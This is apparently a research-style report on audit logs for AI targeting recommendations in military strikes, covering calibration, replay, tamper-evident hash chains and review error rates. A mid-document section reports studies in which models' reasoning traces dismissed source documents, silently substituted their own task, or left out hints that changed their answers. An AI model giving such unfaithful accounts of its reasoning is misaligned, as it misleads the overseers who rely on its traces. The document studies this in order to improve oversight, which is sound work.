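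The settings and screen rows matter most in disputes about ignored warnings, such as the one over Minab. Two anonymous sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that those warnings appeared in military databases and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, so a log of the screen could have preserved their wording. In the harbour case, the same log would show that the reviewers did not ignore a warning, and investigators would turn to T-31 and ask why the age limit went up the day before.

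### What a score of 0.91 means

SiteRank's score amounts to a 91% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among all outputs with a score of s, a share s turn out to be correct:

P(correct | score = s) = s

Reviewers can estimate how reliable a score is by counting how many past recommendations with similar scores were correct. Suppose analysts later checked 400 sites that SiteRank 4.2 had scored between 0.90 and 0.95, and found 300 of them in military use. A recommendation with a score in that range would then have about a 75% chance of being right. A reviewer who read 0.91 as a 91% chance would expect 9 errors in 100 recommendations, but there would be about 25. The estimate is more precise when more sites have been checked. With 300 correct out of 400, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, but with 15 out of 20 it is about 19.

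A detector's track record in one place may not hold in another. For example, a detector might flag 90% of military buildings and 1% of civilian ones. In a district of 10,000 buildings, 200 of them military, it would flag 180 military buildings and 98 civilian ones, so 65% of its flags would be right. In a district of the same size with only 20 military buildings, the same model with the same threshold would flag 18 military buildings and about 100 civilian ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a similar problem in 2003, when targeting systems built for Cold War threats performed poorly on unfamiliar and captured equipment, and American operators learned to distrust the systems' high-confidence classifications.

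The record needs to include the threshold, because it determines what a score leads to. SiteRank showed reviewers everything that scored 0.80 or more. At a threshold of 0.95, the analyst would never have seen the clinic, so whoever chose 0.80 helped put it on the list. Investigators can't infer the threshold from the model version. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model whose users can move the threshold without retraining to send more or fewer uncertain cases to a person. Its log therefore stores the threshold next to the score.

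Track records can also be wrong. If analysts check SiteRank's past answers against the target database, the clinic counts as a success because the database still lists it as a depot. The model would look more accurate than it is, especially where the database is wrong. Damage assessments don't correct this if they only confirm that the bomb destroyed the building. A track record is much more useful if it includes how the checkers established the truth. Solozobov's schema also has a useful field for the date of the model's last calibration.

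### Replay and why it fails

Replay means running the same model version on the stored inputs to see whether it gives the same output. If it does, the record probably contains everything that affected the output. An engineer can then change one input at a time, which shows each input's effect more firmly than any written explanation could. Suppose she removes only the 2018 entry from the harbour case and the score falls from 0.91 to 0.38. That is below the threshold of 0.80, so SiteRank would not have recommended the building without that entry.

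Some models give different answers to the same input on different runs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Operators can turn this randomness off, but small differences can remain because computers round their sums. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on which pair the machine adds first. A server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on its load. This is usually harmless, but it occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely words a model chooses, and the text that follows then differs too.

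A single replay that fails to match is weak evidence of tampering, because the model's output can vary between runs. Investigators can learn more by running the model a hundred times and counting how often it recommends the building. If it does so in 93 runs, the original output was typical, but if it does so in only four, investigators should know that the strike followed from an output that was close to a fluke.

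Live databases cause a different problem because their entries change. By June, somebody has presumably corrected the harbour entry to "clinic". If the replay queries the June database, the model will not recommend the building and will look better than it was in May.

The model itself may also be gone. The Pentagon has already replaced one language model inside Maven with another, and replaying a February recommendation would require the February model. Somebody has to keep the model file itself, because a hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't recreate it. They also have to keep the software the model ran on and perhaps the same type of chip.

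This is especially difficult when a company hosts the model, because it can update the model without changing the model's name. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that states keep the human checkpoints, the tags showing where data came from and the full logs under their own control rather than the company's. That would protect the logs, but replay would still depend on the company. A contract would have to require it to preserve each version the military had used or hand over a copy, and companies guard their model files closely.

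*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs hold enough to repeat a decision but not enough to judge whether the right data was available or whether the model suited the task. SiteRank, for example, might return 0.91 on every run even if that value is wrong, so a perfect replay would not show that the recommendation was sound.

### Copies, references and snapshots

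A log can preserve inputs by copying them, storing references to them (an address and a time), or relying on snapshots, which are copies of a whole database at a given moment. The estimate below assumes 1,000 recommendations a day for 38 days. The daily figure is roughly the number that The Decoder gives for the first day of the Iran war, and 38 days is the period for which Stanley reported targets. The file sizes are guesses. Each recommendation has 50 kilobytes of text, ten images of 20 megabytes and two minutes of video at 5 megabits a second (75 megabytes). The target database is 500 gigabytes, and 1% of it changes each day.

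| Method | Per day | Over 38 days | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every input | 275 GB | 10.5 TB | Stores the same image many times if many recommendations use it |
| References only | 50 MB | 1.9 GB | Fails if anyone edits, moves or deletes the original |
| References plus daily database snapshots | About 5 GB, after a first copy of 500 GB | About 690 GB | Can miss edits between snapshots, and leaves out images and video |

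Even the largest of these totals fits on one big hard drive, but long videos need much more space. Eight hours of footage, about as long as the drone crew followed the car in Kabul, takes up 18 gigabytes at the same quality. If every recommendation came with that much footage, the total would be 18 terabytes a day and 684 terabytes over the campaign. Including the recommendations that reviewers rejected would multiply any of these figures, by ten if they rejected nine out of ten. A large military could afford this, though a unit in the field with a poor connection would have to store its logs locally and send them later. Cost is a weak argument against copying the text and the database entries, where the fault in the harbour case was.

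Recording only a reference to data is risky if the data can change. Latif and colleagues' sample message, for example, refers to an outside source of sensor-calibration data by a web link, a sensor's name and a time. An investigator who follows the link two years later will get the original data only if the service is still running and has kept its history.

The best approach seems to be to copy small, changeable items such as database entries into each record, but store each image or video clip only once and put its address and hash in the records that use it. Anyone who opened the clip later could use the hash to check that it was the same file. The military would also have to exempt clips that existing records refer to from its routine deletion schedule.

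### Prompts, documents and tool calls

The log needs more fields when the system is a language model. Suppose the analyst had asked one what was known about the harbour building, and it had replied with a paragraph describing a depot. The log should then hold the whole prompt, including the analyst's question, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the military or the vendor. It should keep the exact wording because "Confirm that this is the depot" can lead to a different answer from "What is this building used for?"

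The log should also hold the documents the model retrieved, in the version it read, and the search results it did not read. If the clinic's registration ranked ninth and the model read only the first five results, the search was at fault, and a better language model would have made the same mistake.

Agents, models that carry out a series of steps with software tools, produce more to record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that their developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem). The traces should cover the plans that the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. This influence is much harder to record than the other items, because a log can show that a document was in the prompt without showing how much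 it affected the answer. When several agents work together, the Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their logs consistent.

A reasoning trace can mislead a reviewer who does not have the prompt. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to a source document, including documents whose claims they tended to resist. With such documents, 65.1% of the reasoning traces from a Claude Sonnet model dismissed the source, often as misinformation, before giving an answer that departed from it. To someone who read only the trace, this would look like responsible scepticism. They would need the original instruction to see that the model had replaced its task with a different one. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the trace discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that the answer departed from it. An intelligence summary that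 left out a report in this way could look sound to a reviewer.

### Stated reasons and "decision logic"

When a model is asked why it made a recommendation, it generates the explanation in a separate computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation may never use whatever produced the recommendation. The model could produce a plausible explanation from the recommendation alone. Reasoning the model writes before making the recommendation is better evidence because it can influence the recommendation, but it can still leave out factors that mattered.

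*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often reasoning models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Young gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a remark that the user favoured a particular answer. The rate of acknowledgement in the models' reasoning ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the average was 53.9%. An analyst gives this kind of hint by telling a model that the colonel thinks the building is a depot.

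A keyword count in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers shown to users. A military that logged only the answers would lose most of these acknowledgements. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Some researchers think critics make too much of these failures. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that written reasoning can be very informative without reflecting every step the model took. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes nobody needs to establish that the reasoning is faithful. They have a point, and it is a good reason to keep the traces. If SiteRank's successor wrote "this entry is from 2018, but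 I will treat it as current", an investigator would want to read it. But a trace that doesn't mention the old entry is no evidence that the entry played no part.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model's explanation of itself can help people decide what to do even when its faithfulness is questionable. For an investigator, it could suggest which input to test first. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such a test. In its example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and judges this generous. The experimenter inserts the word "secretly" and asks again. If the verdict changes, the word caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Investigators could test the date on the harbour entry in the same way, provided they can still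 replay the model.

Models can also generate these tests. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for the smallest edit to a text that would change their answer, then checked whether the edit worked. Larger models succeeded much more often, but the researchers concluded that users should test each model for this ability rather than assume it.

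All this is a problem for bills that require records of "decision logic". Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, uses the phrase without defining it. The meaning is clear enough for software that follows written rules, where the log lists the rules that applied and the order in which they ran. Solozobov concludes that ordinary logging can't record the equivalent for a neural network, because the network doesn't store its rules or the options it evaluated as separate items that a program could copy. A log can still store the scores a model gave to other labels or targets, but those scores are outputs and don't show how the model produced them.

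A contractor might meet the demand with a paragraph that a language model wrote after the event. The Space Review rejects this kind of explanation as "a plausible account rather than a true one". Such an explanation could be worse than an empty field because an investigator might believe it.

Assaad and Dorsey would go beyond better logs, because they consider black-box models whose reasoning nobody can question ill-suited to military decisions. On that view, a bill that required decision logic would be right to exclude such models. That would rule out most of the AI now in Maven, and Congress is unlikely to do it by accident through an undefined phrase, particularly as Kelly's bill requires these records only "to the maximum extent practicable".

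If legislators want to regulate these models rather than exclude them, they could ask for records that a military can supply: the model version, settings and thresholds, the inputs as the model received them, the scores of the alternatives, and a preserved copy of the model for investigators to test. Human reviewers' typed reasons would still matter. People misremember why they acted, as the Vincennes crew did, but an inquiry can call a reviewer as a witness and ask what "approved as nominated" meant.

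## How can an investigator tell that a log has been altered or is incomplete?

Once the military in the harbour case learned that it had bombed a clinic, user T-31 would have had a reason to change the log line that shows T-31 raising the age limit for warnings from 2 years to 10. If the line showed no change, the missing warning would look like a software fault. In an ordinary log, anyone with administrator access can make that edit without leaving a trace. Cryptography can expose the edit, but it can't show that the original log was complete or true.

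### A chain of hashes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

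hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, followed by entry n)

The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after T-31's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. T-31 sets the age limit to 10 years (edited to 2) | 7c1e | 41d8 |
| 2. SiteRank recommends the building | a905 | e27b |
| 3. Analyst A-12 accepts | 3f62 | 90ac |
| 4. Colonel C-03 approves | d81b | 5e37 |

Suppose T-31 edits entry 1 but doesn't change the stored hashes. An investigator who recomputes the first hash gets 41d8, but the log has 7c1e. If T-31 replaces that hash too, the second hash no longer matches, and so on down the chain.

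However, a computer can recalculate the whole chain instantly, so T-31 could replace all four hashes and the forged log would be consistent. Only someone who had kept the original last hash, d81b, could detect the change. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-made genome designs, reports this weakness in its own log. An administrator who controls both the log and the checking software can rewrite the log from any point. They can also cut off the end, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The remedy is to store the latest hash and the number of entries with someone outside the administrator's control.

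The company Surety has run such a hash chain since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) shows the chain's latest hash, as printed in The New York Times in 2018. Surety would have had to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper to rewrite the chain unnoticed. An armed force could give its hashes to a less public custodian, as long as the custodian didn't answer to the unit that kept the log.

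The interval between deposits matters because anyone controlling the log can still rewrite entries added since the last one. With hourly deposits, the 08:00 hash would have sealed the colonel's 07:41 approval before the strike at 09:32. With a deposit every midnight, the approval could have been changed for more than 16 hours. That is too long, since the analysts in the Kabul case knew within three hours that children had died.

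### Proving one entry with a hash tree

Investigators may be allowed to see one recommendation but not the rest of that day's log. A hash chain is awkward in this case because, to connect the first of 2,000 entries to the last hash, they would need the text of every later entry. If the chain were built from the entries' hashes instead of their text, they would need 1,999 hashes, totalling about 64 kilobytes.

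A hash tree, or Merkle tree, needs far fewer. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one top hash remains, which goes to the custodian. To check entry 3 in a log of eight, the investigator receives the entry and three hashes, and then:

1. hashes entry 3;
2. joins the result to the hash of entry 4 and hashes the pair, which gives a hash covering entries 3 and 4;
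3. joins that to the hash covering entries 1 and 2 and hashes again, which gives a hash covering entries 1 to 4;
4. joins that to the hash covering entries 5 to 8 and hashes once more.

If the computed hash matches the top hash that the custodian holds, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the top hash was deposited.

Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. Ten levels of pairs cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries and eleven cover 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a proof for one entry in a log of 2,000 needs at most 11 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 352 bytes. Some entries need fewer. Under the layout in the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an internet standard for logging the certificates that identify websites, the last 16 of the 2,000 entries need 9 hashes each. The saving is much greater in large logs. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* reports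 a 3-kilobyte proof for one event among 80 million, where a chain might need 800 megabytes.

The other entries stay secret unless their contents are easy to guess. If an entry contains only a building number and the word "approved" or "rejected", an outsider who sees its hash can hash every possible combination until one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

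The same method could help with redacted records. Blacking out a line changes a file's hash, so a redacted copy of an ordinary record would fail the check. If the software built a small hash tree from the fields of each record, the military could withhold the intelligence source and still prove that the reviewer's name and the times had not been changed.

A hash tree can also show that this hour's log contains everything in last hour's log, in the same order. For 2,000 entries this takes at most 12 hashes. The check can expose an operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different auditor, but only if the auditors compare the hashes they have received, as Crosby and Wallach insist they must.

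### Signatures, time stamps and second copies

A hash does not identify who made an entry, so the reviewer can also sign the entry digitally, using a private key that only the reviewer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If reviewer C-03's key is stored on an identity card, the signature shows that someone used the card, but that person may not have been C-03.

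Anyone who steals a signing key can use it to sign a false log. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to limit the damage when an attacker captures a machine. In this kind of scheme, the machine derives a new key from the old one after each entry, using a calculation nobody can reverse, and then erases the old key. An enemy who takes a laptop at noon gets the noon key but can't alter the morning's entries undetected. However, anyone who holds the first key can work out all the later ones, so the method gives little protection against tampering by a headquarters that issued the laptop and kept that key.

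A computer's clock is easy to set back, so the times in a log also need outside confirmation. A time-stamping service receives a hash of an entry, adds the time and signs both. *NovaFabric* (2026) uses well-established methods to seal records of what AI agents did, combining these time stamps with signatures and a hash tree. A time stamp shows only that the entry existed by the stamped time. If an officer approved a target at 07:41 and recorded the approval at 07:55, an accurate stamp would give 07:55, and investigators might ask about the 14-minute gap.

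Whether an investigator can rely on these checks depends on who runs the service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's tool for protecting cloud logs requires users to trust Amazon, which doesn't help when Amazon is a party to the dispute. An investigator faces the same problem when a military stamps and stores its own logs.

A hash can't restore the original, so another party needs to keep a copy, encrypted if necessary. In the IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), outside parties co-sign a log after checking that it works correctly, and may also keep a mirror of it. A second party could do the same for a targeting log.

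Signature schemes can also weaken during the decades a war-crimes case may take. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-found attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, though no working system used HAWK. More seriously, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that another Anthropic result has weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a signature standard in the US government's new security suite, though Anthropic says it is not a practical break. New national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, so a targeting log system bought next year could well depend on ML-DSA. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found further weaknesses, unrelated to the ML-DSA result, which they said posed no immediate threat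 to the public (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026).

Archivists can re-stamp a record and its old signature under a newer scheme before the old one fails. The deposited hash is a second safeguard. A forger in 2040 who had broken ML-DSA could sign a false record, but its hash wouldn't match the one deposited in 2027 unless the hash function had failed too.

### The Gubrud and Altmann proposal

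A treaty could ban autonomous weapons and still allow remotely controlled ones, but the same drone can be either, depending on its software. Armed forces are unlikely to let inspectors read that software, and could load a different version after the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking after each attack that a person had ordered it. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour such a ban. Their scheme works like this:

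1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", a device whose design everyone can examine, stores only the record's hash and the time of the command to engage.
3. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot or missile launch and stores the time. It also receives the hash and time stamp from the console over the data link.
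4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and times from both boxes.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the original record and checks it against the hash.

The second box lets the scheme catch some events that nobody logged, which hashes alone can't do. If a weapon fires and no earlier console command is on record, either the weapon acted autonomously or somebody bypassed the recording system.

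The custody arrangement would also work well for target recommendations. The military would keep its records secret but could no longer change them unnoticed. It could still lose a record or refuse to produce it, but the deposited hash would show that the record had existed, which would have helped somewhat in the case of the Hawija strike footage.

Other parts fit less well. The console record covers only the moments up to the command. In the harbour case, it would show the colonel's screen but not the settings change a day earlier or the analyst's mistake that morning. The software would have to start depositing hashes earlier, when the model made its recommendation or when someone changed its settings. A second box would also have nothing to detect when a reviewer rejected a target.

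The treaty's test is also narrower. The clinic strike would pass the test of human control because a person approved it, even though the approval was based on bad information. Elsewhere in the paper, Gubrud and Altmann propose a stricter standard, under which commanders must be able to distinguish fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". An armed force that followed this standard could hardly use SiteRank as the colonel did.

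They add that anyone who stole the deposited hashes would find only "strings of gibberish". The hashes would hide the contents of the records, but the number and timing of the deposits could still be useful. If a force deposited one hash per recommendation, a sudden jump in deposits might warn an enemy of an offensive days ahead. Depositing one top hash every hour, regardless of how many recommendations were made, would avoid this.

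Few later authors have evaluated the proposal. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) acknowledged that it had "not received wide recognition" and suggested adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) applies a related idea to arms-control declarations, which a state would seal and then reveal in stages.

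Altmann (2024), one of the scheme's inventors, gives the fullest defence of it in *Verification Is Possible*. He argues that the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, and that states could hand over the original records months later, when they no longer mattered to the fighting. He also suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes before any treaty exists, which is close to what a national system for target recommendations would need. But eleven years after the original paper, he was still calling for a systematic study of how states might cheat, which is a large gap in a scheme meant to detect cheating. He quotes a US government commission on AI that called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

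*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) favours checking after the event, using evidence that the accused state doesn't control, such as reaction times too fast for a human or the flight logs of captured drones. This doesn't require the state's cooperation, but it provides clues rather than proof, and a drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself.

### Four failures, and what catches them

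| Failure | Example from the harbour case | Do hashes expose it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered entry | "10 years" becomes "2 years" | Yes, if a custodian already holds the original hash | A second copy, to recover the original |
| Deleted entry | The colonel's approval disappears | Yes, on the same condition | A second copy |
| Event never logged | The analyst sends a colleague the location by phone | No | Sequence numbers, munitions and flight records, alarms |
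| False data faithfully logged | The database calls a clinic a "naval supply depot" | No | Independent sources |

Some events go unlogged by accident. Software may show an officer that an approval has been recorded when the record exists only in temporary memory, where a crash would erase it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines this problem for AI decision records. The obvious fix is to confirm an approval only after saving it to permanent storage.

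A stricter rule would refuse any target that has no log receipt. Under the IETF standard, web browsers are expected to reject unlogged certificates, which gives the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them. Targeting software could likewise refuse to send an unlogged target to an aircraft. But a broken log server might then delay a strike on a missile launcher that was about to fire. Commanders would want an override, and the system should log each use of it as soon as possible.

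Sequence numbers show when entries have gone missing on the way to the log. If recommendation 4,119 follows 4,117, investigators know to ask about 4,118. The model's own software should assign the numbers. If the logging program assigned them and somebody switched it off, it would resume at the next number and leave no gap. Sequence numbers can't reveal a missing record of a location that an analyst phoned in, because it never received a number.

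Counting bombs can reveal some missing log entries. Suppose a squadron starts the day with 60 bombs, receives 20 and ends with 52. Then 28 have left the store. If the log links only 26 to strikes, somebody has to explain the other two, which a crew may have jettisoned. The aircraft's record of when and where it released each weapon can help trace them. For this to work, strikes that involved no AI also need an entry, marked "no AI recommendation". Otherwise, an investigator can't tell a strike planned without AI from one whose log is missing.

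Munitions records don't help with recommendations that reviewers rejected. For those, investigators could compare the log with the number of requests that the model's server handled.

A monitor outside the unit can detect that a log has stopped if the machine writes a short entry every minute, even when nothing is happening. The monitor raises an alarm after, say, five minutes without an entry. If T-31 had switched off logging to change the age limit, the missing entries would show when logging was off, but not what T-31 did during that time.

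Data that was false when it was logged is the hardest failure to catch. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user "could insert garbage" into their log, which would protect the garbage from alteration. Kelsey, who helped design the 1999 scheme, gave a similar warning in a message preserved in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006): such logs work only if the machine records events accurately in the first place. A forger could record a staged review, and its hashes would still match.

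The harbour error was unintentional, and the hashes would match there too. To find the error, investigators need evidence from outside the system, such as the clinic's registration or accounts from its patients. The sealed log would still show that the false label was in the database before the strike and that nobody planted it afterwards as an excuse.

### Logging without a connection

Units near the front lose their connections when they are jammed or turn off their radios to avoid detection. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous systems working with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds. A decision-support system on a command-post laptop is an easier case, since it can store its records until the connection returns. Weak hardware is not a major obstacle, since the software in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*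 (2026), designed for small devices, processed more than 130,000 log entries a second in under 5 megabytes of memory.

Each device can keep its own chain while it is offline. Suppose a laptop deposits the hash of entry 3,412 at 06:00, loses its connection, and returns at noon with entries up to 3,467. Headquarters can check that the 55 new entries follow correctly from the deposited hash, but it can't tell whether there were originally 60, because nobody else held a later hash during those six hours.

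That period is fairly easy to shorten, because a hash is only 256 bits and even a slow radio link of 2,400 bits a second can send one in about a tenth of a second. A unit under strict radio silence could swap hashes with its neighbours by cable or courier, and a forger would then need the neighbours' help. Another option is a tamper-resistant chip that numbers the entries using a counter that can't be turned back.

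An armed force could adapt a rule for late entries from certificate logs. When a certificate log accepts a certificate, it issues a receipt, and its operator must add the entry within a fixed time, the "Maximum Merge Delay". The force could similarly require units to upload their logs within, say, 24 hours of reconnecting and flag any that came later. The central log should add late entries at the end, with both the device's time and the arrival time. Inserting them by date would change the existing hashes, making an honest correction look like tampering.

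Jamming satellite navigation can also deprive devices of accurate time. A typical quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts about 1.7 seconds a day, or 12 seconds a week. This hardly affects the measured length of a review on one laptop, but it can make events on two laptops appear in the wrong order. If the laptops exchange messages, each message can include the sender's latest hash, so an investigator can tell which entries came first without relying on either clock.

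None of these measures saves records on equipment that is lost. For weapons that destroy themselves in an attack, Altmann proposes sending their data to the control station before the attack, but jamming can block that too. If the last deposit was at 06:00 and a shell destroys the laptop at 11:00, the entries made in between are lost. Investigators would know from the deposit that the log had reached entry 3,412, but for the next five hours they would have to rely on munitions counts and survivors' accounts.

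## What can after-action reviewers learn from the logs?

A single log can help explain why one strike went wrong. An after-action review, which is a military's own study of an operation, can use thousands of logs to find out how often a model is wrong, where it fails, and how often the people checking it notice its errors. The reviewers have to match each recommendation with what somebody later learned about the target. This step is the method's weak point because armed forces check some results much more carefully than others.

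### Error rates by version, place and target type

The basic calculation uses only recommendations whose truth somebody has since established:

error rate = wrong recommendations ÷ recommendations checked

A single rate for the whole model can mislead reviewers. In an invented example, a force replaces SiteRank 4.2, the model from the harbour case, with version 4.3 around the time the fighting moves from the desert to coastal towns.

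| | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 40 wrong of 800 (5%) | 12 wrong of 300 (4%) |
| Coastal towns | 40 wrong of 200 (20%) | 126 wrong of 700 (18%) |
| Total | 80 wrong of 1,000 (8%) | 138 wrong of 1,000 (13.8%) |

Version 4.3 did slightly better than version 4.2 in both places, although the totals make it look worse. The total rose because the model is now used mostly in towns, where both versions do badly. A team whose logs left out the location might reinstall version 4.2 and gain nothing. Splitting the figures by target type could expose a similar problem, such as a model that is good at trucks and poor at buildings.

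Reviewers can detect large declines in accuracy quickly. If a model's accuracy fell from 60% to 30% in snow, as Maven's reportedly did, they would need about 42 checked detections in snow and 42 without snow to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with the usual statistical test. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% between two versions of a model, they would need about 690 checked recommendations from each version, which could take months to collect for a rare type of target.

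Replaying logged cases can shorten the wait to find out whether an update is better than the old version. If the team runs both versions on 2,000 stored cases and they give the same answer in 1,940, analysts need to investigate only the other 60, because cases where both are right or both are wrong don't affect which is better. The force could do this before installing the update, though old cases from the desert won't show how either version will perform in a town.

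Maven's published accuracy figures are hard to compare because they cover different objects and places. Its first deployed algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Just Security cites early tank tests with 60% accuracy overall and 30% in snow, results that were already public in 2024. These lower figures therefore don't show a decline from 80%. Maven's training data emphasised deserts at the time, which may partly explain the result in snow.

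The share of real tanks that a model finds doesn't account for false alarms. A model that finds 60 of 100 real tanks might label no buses as tanks, or 500. Targeting logs are better for counting false alarms than misses, because a tank that the model never flagged produces no recommendation to check. To count misses, people have to search a sample of the footage themselves.

Newer public figures mostly concern speed. CSIS reports an unnamed official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. That may be true, but CSIS doesn't give the error rates needed to show it.

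### The targets nobody checks afterwards

Suppose SiteRank makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers reject 200, including 60 of the wrong ones, and the force strikes the other 800. A team that studies only the strikes can find at most 40 errors in 800, or 5%, although the model's true error rate is 10%. If aerial assessments reveal only half of those 40, the measured rate drops to 2.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

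This bias is hard to avoid in ordinary operations. Staff reassess a struck target because the commander needs to know whether to strike it again, but they seldom have such a reason to revisit a rejected one.

The team can correct this by also investigating a random sample of the rejected targets. If it picks 50 of the 200 and finds the model was wrong about 15, it can estimate 60 errors among all 200, with a 95% interval of roughly 38 to 88. It could use continued surveillance or local records to check these targets, such as the clinic's registration in the harbour case. It would also need the reviewers' reasons for rejecting them, because a rejection doesn't always mean the model was wrong. A commander may reject a genuine depot because too many people live next door.

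A bomb can destroy the evidence of what a building was. The military's classification of the dead can also hide an error. Experts told The Intercept (2019) that relaxed targeting standards could be one reason American strikes kill civilians whom the military then counts as combatants. If the military classifies the dead as fighters using criteria as loose as those it used to target them, the recommendation will nearly always look correct.

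Official findings can also change long after a strike. US Africa Command denied for a year that its strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 had killed civilians, then admitted that it had, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Airwars also reports that the Pentagon's acknowledgement of the civilian deaths from its two Yemen strikes in 2025 became public only in August 2026. A review team therefore has to recalculate old rates when findings change, and say when it last did so.

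Logs need separate entries for civilian deaths and model errors, because a strike on a real depot can kill people living nearby, and a strike on an empty house that the model misclassified as a depot may kill nobody.

### Time, sources and rejections

The logs also record how long reviewers had each recommendation open, which sources they looked at, and what they changed or rejected. The team should compare the full spread of times with the difficulty of the cases, because an average can hide how reviewers divided their time. A reviewer who averages one minute may spend a minute on every recommendation, or 20 seconds on each of six and five minutes on the seventh, which could be better if the seventh was the doubtful one. A long time doesn't necessarily mean a careful review, because the reviewer may have stepped away with the recommendation open.

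The record of opened sources is often more useful. In the harbour case, the analyst and the colonel both approved the clinic as a target without opening the tab that held the date of the database entry. If the logs showed that hardly anyone opened that tab in a thousand reviews, it would be a mistake to blame these two people, and the designers should put the date on the main screen.

A short review can be a good one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking court cases in which a judge may rule against a defendant who never responded. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant evidence, they worked 24% to 34% faster and were also more accurate, in a sample of 204. A targeting tool that takes the reviewer straight to the evidence might save time in the same way. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because they knew the right answers.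 A log of screen time doesn't contain those, so after-action reviewers can't use it alone to tell whether a short review was a good one.

A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. If the model is right 98% of the time and reviewers accept 98% of its recommendations, they may be doing well, but they are relying on the model too much if they accept the wrong recommendations.

### The Lavender dispute

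The best-known claim about review times concerns Lavender, the Israeli system. It comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One of them, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, handled dozens a day, and checked only that the person was a man, which he could tell from the voice. An assessment of likely civilian harm still followed.

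According to the same investigation, this practice began about two weeks into the Gaza war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, so the army let officers rely on the system. Random sampling was the right method. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7% to 14%.

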